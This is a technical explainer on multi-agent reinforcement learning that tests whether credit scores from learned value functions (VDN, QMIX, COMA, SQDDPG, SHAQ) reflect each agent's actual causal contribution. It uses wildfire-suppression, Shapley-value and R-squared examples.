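# Testing whether credit scores from a learned value function match what agents in a team actually contributed

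## How a value function learned for a team assigns credit to each agent

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error to carry out a task together. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, a unit in a video game or a simulated fire crew. The team receives rewards, numbers that measure how well the task is going, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agents' behaviour to increase the total reward. Many of these algorithms also learn to predict how much reward is still to come. Researchers can use these predictions to calculate a credit score for each agent, a number meant to measure how much that agent, or one of its actions, contributed to the team's result. They have printed these scores beside recordings of the agents at work to explain who did what. One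 can test whether the scores match what the agents contributed, and what to test depends on how the scores are calculated.

### One reward for the whole team

The usual formal model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, describes it as a loop in which all agents choose actions at the same time, each from its own partial view of the world. The world then changes, each agent receives a new observation, and the team receives one joint reward.

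*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) simulates four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fighting a fire that spreads randomly over a 64-by-64 grid. Each agent sees a 21-by-21-cell window around itself and a coarse summary of the whole fire, but not where its teammates are. At every step, it picks one of 20 combinations of a move and a suppression action. All eight agents then receive the same reward, the negative of the burning added in that step.

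Suppose little burns in some step, so the reward is good. One crew may have cut the line that stopped the fire, while an aircraft wet a cell that another crew had already soaked and a bulldozer drove about far from the flames. They all get the same reward, which, as Moghaddasi points out, follows useful, redundant and ineffective actions alike. Researchers call the task of telling these actions apart the credit assignment problem.

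Researchers took up the credit assignment problem mainly because it interferes with learning. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a two-player soccer team whose reward is the number of goals. The weaker player's shots have much worse results on average than the stronger player's, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and becomes a "lazy agent". An agent may also receive reward for something a teammate did out of its sight. Most of the scores described below were first designed as training signals to address these problems, and were only later used as explanations.

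### Policy, return, value function, critic

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. The rule often assigns a probability to each action. For example, a crew with fire two cells to the north might dig with probability 0.7 and retreat with probability 0.3.

The *return* is the total reward the team collects from a given moment to the end of the episode, an episode being one run of the task. If the remaining rewards are −2, −1 and 0, the return is −3. Most algorithms give later rewards a little less weight, through a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

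$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ the return in the example is −2.9.

A *value function* predicts the return. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the expected sum of rewards under a given policy. The expectation averages over chance, so if the same moment of a fire leads to a return of −3 half the time and −9 the other half, its correct value is −6. The version written $V(s)$ predicts the return from the state $s$ alone, while $Q(s, \mathbf{u})$ also uses the joint action $\mathbf{u}$, which lists what every agent does at that moment.

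In any sizeable task, a neural network has to learn this function from experience. A common method compares each prediction with the reward that follows plus the network's next prediction. If the network predicted −6, and the team then received −2 and reached a situation with a predicted value of −3, the target is −5, and training moves the first prediction slightly towards it. The data contain only the team's reward, so any credit for an individual agent comes from how a method builds the network or from what it subtracts afterwards.

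A *critic* is a value function used only during training, to identify which of the policy's actions did better than expected. If the critic estimates a crew's expected return at −6 on average and −4 if it digs, training makes digging more likely in that situation.

### Splitting the team's value: VDN and QMIX

Value decomposition trains one value per agent so that together they yield the team's value. The simplest form is the value decomposition network, VDN, which Sunehag and colleagues introduced. It assumes that the team's value is a sum:

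$$Q_{tot} \approx Q_1(h_1, a_1) + Q_2(h_2, a_2) + \dots + Q_n(h_n, a_n)$$

Here $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done so far, and $a_i$ is its action. Each agent's network outputs a value for each action available to it. Training adds up the values of the actions taken, compares the sum with the team's target, and passes the error back through the sum into all the networks. An agent's credit score is its term in the sum. If the crew's term is 5 and the aircraft's is 2, the crew seems to have contributed more.

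Training constrains only the total of the agents' terms. Amato notes that an agent's term does not estimate any particular return and "can be any arbitrary value in the sum". For example, if the crew's term is 5 and the aircraft's is 2, moving 3 points from the crew to the aircraft at every moment makes them 2 and 5. The total stays at 7, and each agent still ranks its own actions as before. Both versions fit the training target equally well, although the aircraft now has the larger term. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023), which builds on VDN, describes the credit as depending on how well an agent's own state and action predict the team's return. But an agent can be well placed to predict a reward it did not help bring about, for example when it merely watches a teammate approach the goal.

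A sum also leaves no room for teamwork. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained VDN and their own method, QMIX, for 5,000 episodes on a small game for two agents. In one of its situations the team earns 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The two methods learned these values:

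| Agent 1, agent 2 | True payoff | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| B, B | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

When agent 2 switches from A to B, the team's reward rises by 1 if agent 1 plays A and by 7 if agent 1 plays B. VDN estimates a rise of 4.18 in both cases, because it adds up one term per agent and agent 2's term cannot depend on what agent 1 does. This error also lowered VDN's reward, because at an earlier choice in the game it took a safe branch worth 7 instead of the branch where the team could earn 8.

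QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network, a second neural network that takes in all the agents' values and outputs the team's value. The output may never fall when an agent's value rises, or $\partial Q_{tot} / \partial Q_i \ge 0$. QMIX enforces this restriction by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixing network. Another network computes those weights from the full state of the world, so an agent's value may affect the team's value a lot at one moment and very little at the next. The restriction guarantees that when every agent picks the action with its own highest value, the joint action also has the highest team value, so the agents can choose separately. But it also means QMIX cannot exactly represent payoffs where each agent's best action depends on what the other does at the same moment, as happens if the payoff for A, A is raised from 0 to 2.

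In QMIX, people treat each agent's value before mixing as its credit. This value is not in units of reward. An agent with a value of 3 has not necessarily contributed more than one with a value of 2, because the mixing network may give the second agent's value more weight.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives: COMA

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proposed, does not split the team's value at all. It trains a single critic $Q(s, \mathbf{u})$ for the whole team and obtains an agent's credit by subtraction. The credit, called the counterfactual advantage, is the value of the action taken minus the average value of all the agent's possible actions, weighted by the agent's own policy:

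$$A^a(s, \mathbf{u}) = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u' \mid \tau^a)\, Q(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, u'))$$

Here $\pi^a(u' \mid \tau^a)$ is the probability that agent $a$ chooses action $u'$ given its history $\tau^a$, and $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ denotes the other agents' actions, which are held fixed.

Take a crew with three actions, and let the critic predict how many cells the team will save after each:

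| Action | Probability under the policy | Predicted cells saved | Credit if taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig | 0.5 | 10 | +2.4 |
| Spray | 0.3 | 6 | −1.6 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 4 | −3.6 |

The weighted average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.6, and each action's credit is its predicted value minus this average. Waiting gets −3.6 even though the team still saves four cells. If further training makes the crew dig with probability 0.9 and take each of the other two actions with probability 0.05, the average rises to 9.5 and the credit for digging drops from 2.4 to 0.5, although the fire, the teammates and the predictions have not changed. A COMA score therefore compares an action with what the agent usually does, so an agent that reliably chooses the best action gets little credit for it.

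The idea comes from the difference reward, which is the team's result minus the result had one agent not acted. Calculating it normally takes an extra simulation for each agent. COMA uses a critic instead, which takes less computation. The critic's network also stays small because it takes the teammates' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each action of the agent in question. Otherwise, the critic for the wildfire team would need about 26 billion outputs, one for each of the team's 20⁸ joint actions. However, Moghaddasi, who trained critics of this kind, notes that at any given moment the critic gets an outcome only for the action taken. It can learn about the other 19 only from other moments and through the weights that all its predictions share, yet all 20 predictions are used to calculate the credit.

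Amato calls COMA very influential but no longer widely used, because newer methods tend to outperform it. COMA's formula is still the standard example of how to assign credit using a learned critic.

### Learning approximate Shapley values: SQDDPG and SHAQ

Two further methods use the Shapley value from game theory, which is an agent's added value averaged over all orders in which the agents could join the team. The first is SQDDPG, introduced in *Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). Its critic draws a random order of the agents, which determines who joins before agent $i$. A network then takes the state and the actions of agent $i$ and those earlier agents, with zeros in place of everyone else's actions, and estimates what agent $i$ adds. The agent's score is the average of these estimates over $M$ random orders. In two of the three test tasks $M$ was 1, so each score used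 a single order.

Training then adjusts the network until the total of all agents' scores fits the team's reward, much as in VDN. The team is always complete when it earns that reward, so the network's estimate of what an agent would add to a smaller group is never tested on such a group. Training constrains that estimate only through the total.

SHAQ (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) is a form of value decomposition that stays closer to VDN. Like VDN, it adds up the agents' values, but it first multiplies each by a factor. The factor is 1 when the agent takes the action it values most. For any other action, SHAQ learns the factor using randomly drawn groups of teammates. If every factor were 1, SHAQ would be the same as VDN. According to SHAQ's theory, when all agents take their best actions, each receives an equal share of the team's value, whatever its role. In a recording of a well-trained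 team, the scores should therefore be nearly equal and differ mainly where an agent departs from its best action.

### Which of these numbers take part in acting

All five methods use more information during training than the agents have when they act, and all discard some components afterwards. They differ in whether they keep the component that supplies the credit score.

| Method | Number read as credit | What chooses the action after training | What only training uses |
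|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | Agent's own value | The same values | The sum |
| QMIX | Agent's own value, before mixing | The same values | The mixing network |
| SHAQ | Agent's own value, as an approximate Shapley value | The same values | The learned factors |
| COMA | Value of the action minus the weighted average | A separate policy | The critic |
| SQDDPG | Average added value over sampled orders | A separate policy | The critic |

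In VDN, QMIX and SHAQ, each agent chooses the action with the highest value under its own value function, so raising a crew's value for retreating above its value for digging would make the crew retreat. In COMA and SQDDPG, the critic shapes the agents' policies during training but plays no part in their decisions during the recorded episode, so deleting it after training would not change their behavior.

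The two groups also differ in what their scores can reflect. Foerster and colleagues give COMA's critic the actions of all the agents and, if available, the full state. COMA's score for a crew may therefore respond to a change of wind on the far side of the map that the crew could not observe. A VDN value depends only on the agent's own history, so it cannot respond to anything that has not affected that history.

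An agent chooses an action by comparing the values of its own options. The choice doesn't depend on whether its value is higher than a teammate's, but viewers make that comparison when they see two agents' scores side by side. The values that drive behaviour are therefore not necessarily the better measure of contribution.

### Scores beside a recorded episode

These numbers are appealing because training already produces them, one per agent per step, and displaying them takes almost no extra work. Obtaining a difference reward by simulation is much more demanding because, as Moghaddasi notes, it requires a simulator that can be restored to any moment and an additional run for each agent.

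In 2017, Sunehag and colleagues plotted two agents' learned values over time, together with the rewards, and released a video of the same game. In this game, Fetch, the agents carry items back to a drop point, and the team earns 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. Agent 2's value rises sharply shortly before it delivers an item, while the rewards don't show which agent earned them. Sunehag and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to break the team's value into sensible components. Fetch is a favourable case because a single agent triggers each reward, so adding the agents' values together suits it well. The SQDDPG and SHAQ papers later set their own scores beside a plotted trajectory and beside frames of a game, and presented them as more explainable than those of rival methods.

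## Deciding which effect a score should match

Suppose a recording of a fire shows the number 4.2 beside a hand crew. A viewer might take it to mean that the crew saved 4.2 cells, was doing something useful at that moment, or chose its action because of that number. These are different claims, and evidence for one can leave the others untested. A test therefore has to start by stating what the score is supposed to measure.

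### Five claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The value function predicts returns | Compare its predictions with the returns the team then collects, in episodes outside the training data |
| The score goes along with visible behaviour | Correlate it with something observable, such as a crew's distance to the fire, over many episodes |
| The score equals the causal effect of an action | Replay the same moment with a different action and compare the results |
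| The score helps someone choose where to intervene | Let people choose interventions with and without the score, and compare how much the team improves |
| The score shows how the policy decides | Change the part of the policy's computation that the score supposedly describes, and check whether the actions change as expected |

A score can easily correlate with an agent's behaviour without matching the effect of that behaviour. For example, crews close to the fire may get high scores even though one of them only wets cells that a teammate has already soaked.

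An exact causal effect can also be a poor guide to intervention. In the earlier COMA example, spraying gets a credit of −1.6, which correctly compares it with what the crew usually does. But ordering the crew to dig instead of spraying would gain four cells. Even if COMA's scores matched every effect exactly, they would not show how the crew decides, because the crew acts without the critic.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, draw a similar distinction for single agents. They divide credit among the features an agent observes, such as its own speed, rather than among teammates. They distinguish between explaining an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes, and they argue that earlier work with Shapley values often confused these. Their previous paper, *Explaining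 Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), covers the case closest to credit scores, in which Shapley values are applied to a value function. This explains the function's predictions but not the agent's performance or behaviour. Similarly, dividing a critic's prediction among teammates gives each agent a share of the prediction, which is a share of what the team achieved only if the critic is right.

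The word "credit" most strongly suggests the causal claim. A score is *faithful* if it matches the causal effect that people present it as measuring. We can apply this definition only after naming the effect, and there are several to choose from.

### Effects a score could be meant to match

A causal effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. The candidates differ mainly in what "otherwise" means:

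- For the difference reward, the agent does nothing.
- For the counterfactual advantage, the agent does what it usually does.
- Randomising an agent's actions replaces them with random choices, for one step or for a whole episode.
- Removing an agent takes it out of the task altogether. Its teammates may then behave differently, and it no longer stands in their way.
- For the Shapley value, the agent is missing from each possible group of teammates, and not only from the full team.
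- Equal shares involve no alternative at all. One divides the team's result by the number of agents.

Even "does nothing" has to be defined. Moghaddasi calculates a difference reward for training by replaying a single step of the fire without the agent's suppression but with the agent's movement unchanged. A crew that spends the step walking towards the fire therefore gets a difference reward of zero for that step, although the walk makes its later work possible. Removing the walk and running the simulation to the end of the episode could show a large effect. So a claim about credit also has to be specific about how far ahead the effect is measured and whether teammates may react to the change.

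### Three crews and one burning cell

Crews A and B both wet the same burning cell. Either crew alone would save 10 units of forest, and the two together also save 10. Crew C is idle and too far away for any of its actions to matter.

If A had done nothing, B would still have saved the 10 units, so A's difference reward is 0. B and C also get 0 by the same reasoning. The Shapley value averages what a crew adds when the crews arrive one at a time, over all possible orders. A arrives before B in three of the six orders. It adds 10 in those three and nothing in the others, so its Shapley value is 5. B also gets 5, and C gets 0.

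If the cell instead goes out only when both A and B wet it, the team saves nothing without A, so A's difference reward rises to 10, and so does B's. In the Shapley calculation, whichever of the two arrives later now adds the 10, so the averages are again 5, 5 and 0.

The table also includes a counterfactual advantage for crews that wet the cell with probability 0.8 and otherwise wait, and a version in which a coin toss decides between wetting and waiting.

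| Effect | Either crew is enough: A, B, C | Both crews are needed: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 0 |
| Counterfactual advantage | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| Coin toss in place of the action | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| Shapley value | 5, 5, 0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| Equal shares | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 |

These rows are all correct. They compare the same event with different alternatives and suit different purposes. If either crew is enough and a dispatcher wants to send one elsewhere, the difference rewards correctly show that A or B can leave without reducing the result. But a dispatcher who reads the zeros as "neither crew matters" and withdraws both will lose all 10 units. The Shapley values avoid that mistake because they show that A and B together account for the whole result. However, A's Shapley value is 5 under both rules, although withdrawing A alone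 loses nothing under one and all 10 units under the other.

The difference rewards also don't add up to the team's result. They total 0 under one rule and 20 under the other, while the team saves 10 both times. This is a problem only if someone presents them as shares of that result.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) includes an experiment with the same structure. Blame here means how much of a team's lost return to attribute to each agent. Four agents choose between two actions at every step, and the team earns +1 if at least $m$ of them choose action 1 and −1 otherwise. All four always choose action 0, so the team earns −1 every time. The simplest blame score for an agent is how much the team would gain if that agent alone switched to its best policy.

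With $m = 1$, any agent could have rescued the team alone, so each is blamed for the entire loss and the four scores add up to four times that loss. With $m = 2$, no agent could have changed the outcome alone, so all four scores are zero. This reverses the pattern of the crews because the experiment measures what a missing action would have added, while the crews' difference rewards measure what an existing action added. Shapley values always add up to exactly the amount lost.

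That does not make it the best choice for every purpose. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no blame score can have all of the following properties:

- The scores add up to the loss.
- Agents with equal influence get equal blame.
- Agents with no influence get none.
- An agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that serves the team at least as well.

The Shapley value has the first three, so it cannot have the last. An example is a grid world where one agent steers and another can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. The overriding agent plans with a model of the steering agent, and it serves the team best when that model is correct. Its blame is lowest in that case under the simple score, but not under the Shapley value. Someone who wants to encourage good decisions might prefer the simple score, even though it can count the same loss against four agents.

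### What the Shapley axioms guarantee

People often defend Shapley-based credit by pointing to its axioms, and the axioms do single it out. Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing a result satisfies four conditions, which Beechey and colleagues state as follows:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the full team's result minus the result with nobody present.
- Symmetry: two agents that would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
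- Nullity: an agent that would add nothing to any group gets zero.
- Linearity: if the result is a sum of two parts, such as trees saved and houses saved, an agent's share is the sum of its shares in the two parts.

In one example, a parliament of 100 members has two parties of 49 and one of 2. A bill needs a majority to pass, so any two parties can pass it together but none can pass it alone. The Shapley value gives each party one third of the credit. The small party gets as much as the large ones because the value depends on what each possible group of parties could achieve, including groups that never form.

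Without nullity, a method can satisfy the other three axioms and still credit an agent that did nothing. Equal shares, for example, add up to the result, treat equal agents equally and respect sums, but they give the idle crew C 3.33 units. Beechey and colleagues describe nullity as a consequence of the other three axioms, but this example shows that it is not.

Some methods do this on purpose. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, divide half the team's value equally and the other half by Shapley value, modeled on a base salary plus a performance bonus. This rule would give crews A and B 4.17 each and crew C 1.67. They chose the mixture to keep training stable, which is a reasonable aim for a training signal, but C's 1.67 would be misleading as a measure of C's effect on the fire.

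The axioms govern how to divide credit given estimates of what each group of agents would achieve, but they do not guarantee that those estimates are correct. Suppose a critic has wrongly learned that A alone would save 10 units and B alone would save none. The exact Shapley values computed from these estimates are 10 for A, 0 for B and 0 for the third agent. This division satisfies all four axioms, but the scores of A and B are each off by 5.

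This can easily happen in SQDDPG, where nothing checks the critic's estimates for smaller groups. A learned network also only approximates the division. Training can push the scores towards the right total, but if the correct scores are 5, 5 and 0, scores of 6, 3 and 1 also add up to 10 and violate both symmetry and nullity. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2024), a thesis by the SHAQ paper's first author, identifies a "direct approximation problem" in SQDDPG and proposes another algorithm to address it.

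### Equal credit in SHAQ and VDN

SHAQ is a harder case, because here the theory itself leads away from contribution. In the SHAQ paper, Wang and colleagues assume that each agent's value is the team's value multiplied by a positive factor, minus an offset:

$$Q_i = w_i\,Q - b_i, \qquad w_i > 0,\quad b_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \frac{b_i}{w_i} = 0$$

They combine this with efficiency to get $w_i = 1/N$ for an agent taking its best action, where $N$ is the number of agents. SHAQ's equal shares, which they describe as extremely fair, come from this result.

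This gives each of the three crews 3.33, including C, which counts as acting optimally because nothing it could do would help. But C's Shapley value is 0, and the same paper proves that its version of the Shapley value gives zero to an agent that adds nothing. The two results conflict. The offsets cannot be negative and their weighted sum must be zero, so every offset is zero. Each agent's value is then a positive fraction of the team's value, so it cannot be zero while the team's value is positive.

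The equality is also partly a choice. According to the paper's appendix, $1/N$ is one solution among others. Any positive factors that add up to 1 satisfy the equations, such as 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The theory also assumes that two groups working together achieve at least the sum of what they would achieve separately. When either crew is enough, A and B would each save 10 alone but only 10 together, so the theory does not cover that case.

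Equal shares appear in VDN too. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out which values a VDN-style sum reaches in one round of fitting. They assume that the agents explore independently and that each can recognise the full state from its own observation. In a given state, one can write the result for agent $i$ as

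$$Q_i(a_i) = \big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid a_i] - \mathbb{E}[y]\big) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[y]}{n} + c_i$$

Here $y$ is the team's training target, $n$ is the number of agents, and the averages run over what the agents did in the training data. The bracketed term is how much better the team does when the agent takes this action than it does on average. The next term is an equal share of the average result. The last term is the arbitrary shift of value between agents that VDN's sum allows. For crew C the bracketed term is zero, so its score is a third of the average result plus an arbitrary number.

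Subtracting one of C's action values from another cancels both extra terms and correctly shows that C's choice made no difference. Treating a single value as C's contribution leaves those terms in, so comparing teammates' values is much less reliable than comparing the values of one agent's own actions.

A SHAQ score below the equal share could help a viewer find mistakes, but it is closer to a rating of the agent's decision than a measure of its contribution. If one aircraft puts out the fire while seven crews have nothing useful to do, all eight would receive equal scores. On a small task in the video game StarCraft II, Wang and colleagues found almost identical values for agents acting optimally, both with SHAQ and with VDN and QMIX. Near-equal scores are therefore weak evidence that a method has learned Shapley values.

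### Shapley values from running smaller teams

Running the smaller groups avoids the need for a learned critic. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) did this with trained teams in *Collective eXplainable AI*. For each agent, they drew a random group of teammates, played one episode with the agent and one without it, and subtracted the team's reward without the agent from its reward with the agent. The average over many pairs of episodes estimates the agent's Shapley value. With five agents and 1,000 pairs per agent, this took about ten hours on a six-core desktop processor.

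In a chase game, three predators had speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0. Their Shapley values were in the same order as their speeds and the number of times each caught the prey. This order is plausible, but the number of catches is an imperfect measure of contribution, since a predator can also help by driving the prey towards a teammate.

In Heuillet and colleagues' other task, Harvest, six agents collect apples from trees that stop producing if the agents pick every apple. One agent had a value close to zero. In the recordings it wandered without harvesting anything, and removing it left the team's reward at around 450 and hardly changed the other agents' values.

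Removing the agent was a causal check, but on an easy case. An agent that adds nothing to any group has a Shapley value of zero, and the team loses nothing when it leaves, so the two effects agree. They may well disagree for the five productive agents, as they do for crews A and B.

The experiment also shows that an agent's measured contribution depends heavily on what replaces it. Heuillet and colleagues tried stand-ins that did nothing, acted at random, or took the actions of a randomly chosen teammate. In Harvest, the values obtained with idle stand-ins differed from those obtained with teammates' actions by 73.1 reward units on average, a large gap given that the whole team earns about 450. The researchers recommend idle stand-ins because agents moving at random can strip the trees and disturb the game. This is sensible for measuring what an agent adds compared with standing still, but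 a different stand-in would measure a different effect.

Heuillet and colleagues state that their values are averages and cannot explain a particular episode or action. An agent's score would stay the same in every frame of a recording, even if the agent spent that episode blocking its teammates. The values are averages because every run starts a new episode with new random events. The Shapley formula doesn't require this. One could apply it to a single saved moment and continue play from there with each group of agents, but the eight wildfire agents would form 256 groups, each of which would need many replays.

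## Why predicting the team's return well does not make the credit right

Replaying a moment with every possible group of agents is expensive, so researchers usually check a learned value function in a cheaper way. They compare its predictions with the returns that the team goes on to collect. The usual summary is R-squared, which is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the predictions do no better than always guessing the average return:

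$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared prediction error}}{\text{variance of the returns}}$$

A value function can score close to 1 on this check and still give the wrong credit. This can happen because credit is a small difference between large values, the training data contain no outcomes for actions that nobody took, and many different ways of splitting credit among the agents add up to the same total.

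### Fitting the targets and fitting the returns

A low training error does not even guarantee good predictions of the return. Most training targets include the network's own prediction of later rewards, so if that prediction is wrong, the network can match its target exactly and still be wrong about the return.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, measured this gap for single agents that control simulated walking robots. The value networks' predictions closely matched their targets, even at moments held out from training, but at the held-out moments they differed from the actual returns by about 50%. At moments used for training, the predictions were also close to the actual returns, so a check on the training data would not have revealed the problem.

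These inaccurate networks were still very useful, since agents trained without one collected almost ten times less reward. The training algorithm subtracts the predicted value from the return only to reduce noise, and subtracting any number that does not depend on the chosen action leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. An inaccurate prediction removes less of the noise. Foerster and colleagues point out that subtracting COMA's average also leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. Good performance after training is therefore weak evidence that the values are right. The problem persisted with later methods. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (Marchesini and Amato, 2023) still describes value networks as difficult to fit to the actual return.

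### Small differences between large values

Suppose a value function predicts actual returns well in new episodes. The returns have a standard deviation of 10 and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 2, so R-squared is 1 − 2²/10² = 0.96. A single crew's choice affects the return much less than the fire as a whole does, so suppose the true credit has a standard deviation of only 0.2.

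For simplicity, the credit for digging here is the predicted return after digging minus the predicted return after waiting. If the errors in the two predictions are independent, the error in the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, which is fourteen times the true gain of 0.2 from digging. The crew could easily get a score of +3 or −2.5.

R-squared stays high because most of the variation in returns comes from things that one agent's next action cannot change, such as where the fire started and how far it has already spread. A value function that predicted the effect of the situation perfectly but ignored the crew's action would have an R-squared of 1 − 0.2²/10² = 0.9996, and it would give every action a credit of zero. If it gave every credit the right size but the wrong sign, R-squared would still be 0.9984.

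COMA subtracts an average over all the agent's actions, which helps only a little. With 20 equally likely actions and independent errors, the errors in the average largely cancel, but the error in the chosen action's value remains. The credit is then off by about 1.9, still almost ten times its true size. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) found in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that difference rewards stayed fairly accurate when symmetric random noise was added to the values being averaged. However, their test kept the reward for the chosen action exact, whereas COMA has to predict both terms.

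Errors also cancel when they affect both actions alike. If a value function underestimates how dry the forest is, it will overestimate the return after digging and after waiting by nearly the same amount, and the subtraction removes most of the mistake. An error specific to one action stays. For example, the function may overrate digging because crews in the training data mostly dug at small fires. If the two errors have a standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation $\rho$, the error in the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. With $\sigma = 2$, this gives:

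| Correlation between the two errors | Error in the difference | Relative to a credit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 14 times |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 4.5 times |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.45 times |

R-squared is 0.96 in every row, so we can't use it to tell which row applies. A low R-squared doesn't prove that the credit is wrong either, because adding 50 to every prediction would make R-squared much lower without changing any credit.

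Learned values can be much larger than the differences between actions. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) report that a network trained on the single-player Atari game Seaquest gave states an average value of about 15, while its values for the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average. A 1% error in a value of 15 is 0.15, nearly four times that gap. These are the network's own estimates, so the true gap could be different. In a team, the return also depends on the other agents' actions, so I expect the share due to one agent's action to be smaller still.

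Moghaddasi found the predicted pattern in a team. The critics predicted returns with an R-squared above 0.9, but the credit they assigned was many times larger than the credit measured with replays.

### Actions that nobody took

COMA's credit also depends on the critic's predicted values for actions the agent did not take. The critic gets no outcome for those actions at that moment, and Moghaddasi proves that fitting the recorded outcomes does not determine their values.

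Let the data consist of moments $z_k$, joint actions $\mathbf{u}_k$ and fixed targets $y_k$. Training looks for a value function $q$ that makes the total squared error small:

$$L(q) = \sum_k \big(q(z_k, \mathbf{u}_k) - y_k\big)^2$$

Take a recorded moment at which an agent chose action $a$. Let $b$ be another action, which its policy chooses with probability $p_b > 0$, and suppose the data never combine $b$ with the same moment and the same teammates' actions. Now add any number $\lambda$ to the prediction for that one missing combination. No term in the sum contains it, so $L$ stays the same. The predicted value of $a$ also stays the same, but the weighted average that COMA subtracts from it rises by $p_b\lambda$. The credit for the action taken therefore changes to

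$$A_{\text{new}}(a) = A_{\text{old}}(a) - p_b\lambda$$

Since $\lambda$ can be any number, the same data and the same fit are compatible with any credit at all.

In the earlier COMA example, digging gets a credit of +2.4, and the crew waits with probability 0.2. Suppose the crew dug at this moment and the data contain no case of it waiting then. Raising the prediction for waiting from 4 to 24 cells increases the average from 7.6 to 11.6, and the credit for digging drops to −1.6. The most useful action now looks harmful, but R-squared on the recorded actions has not changed.

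The proof assumes an unrestricted function class, meaning the value function can change one prediction without changing any other. A lookup table with a separate entry for every moment and joint action can do this. With such a table, the credit is determined only if the data cover every alternative and the values match the correct average outcomes.

The wildfire team cannot get that much coverage. If only one of its eight agents changes its action, there are 152 alternative joint actions at any moment, 19 for each agent. Even if all agents chose uniformly at random and the team returned to exactly the same moment a million times, practically all 152 would still be missing by Moghaddasi's formula, because each is one of 25.6 billion joint actions. A whole training run contained only about 375,000 joint decisions, spread over many different moments.

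Unlike a lookup table, a neural network uses the same weights for all its predictions. Raising the value of waiting at one moment therefore also raises it at similar moments, including some where a crew did wait and the data contradict the change. Training thus settles on values for untaken actions by generalising from other moments, and these values may be right. But if crews in the data waited mostly when a teammate had the fire under control, the network may rate waiting as harmless at a moment when no teammate is near. If the crew digs at that moment, the recorded return will not reveal the mistake.

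VDN's sum restricts the values further. For a given state, it has 160 terms to learn instead of 25.6 billion values, which means much less data can determine the effect of an agent's choice. However, the formula that Wang and colleagues derived for such sums averages over the teammates' actions in the training data. In the earlier example, either crew A or crew B can save 10 units alone. If B wets the cell in 80% of the data, regardless of what A does, the team saves 10 on average when A wets it and 8 when A waits, so VDN learns a difference of 2. A's actual effect is 0 when B wets the cell and 10 when B does not.

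Castellini and colleagues tested a COMA critic on both common and rarely taken actions. They used two tasks on a 10-by-10 grid. In one, rovers had to spread out to cover landmarks, and in the other, predators had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. The researchers sampled some states and joint actions from episodes the policies had played, and others uniformly from all possible states and actions. For each sample, they compared the critic's value with the average return over 100 rollouts, or continuations played with the learned policies.

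In the rover task, the critic overestimated most values, and its errors grew with the number of agents, even on samples from episodes the agents had played. In the chase, it mostly underestimated them. Its error became very low with more predators, yet COMA with five or eight predators did worse than agents that learned independently. Castellini and colleagues suggest that the critic had converged to the values of a poor policy, which gave the predators little guidance towards a better one.

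This comparison is a stricter test than R-squared on recorded actions, but it still measures the error in each value separately. If the critic overestimated all of an agent's actions equally, the errors would cancel in the credit, but much smaller errors that differed between actions would not. The results therefore do not show how accurate the critic's credit was.

### Different splits with the same total

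In VDN and QMIX, different ways of dividing the team's value among the agents can also give the same fit. As the earlier VDN example showed, moving a constant from one agent's values to another's can reverse which agent appears to contribute more. R-squared does not change, because every prediction for the team stays the same.

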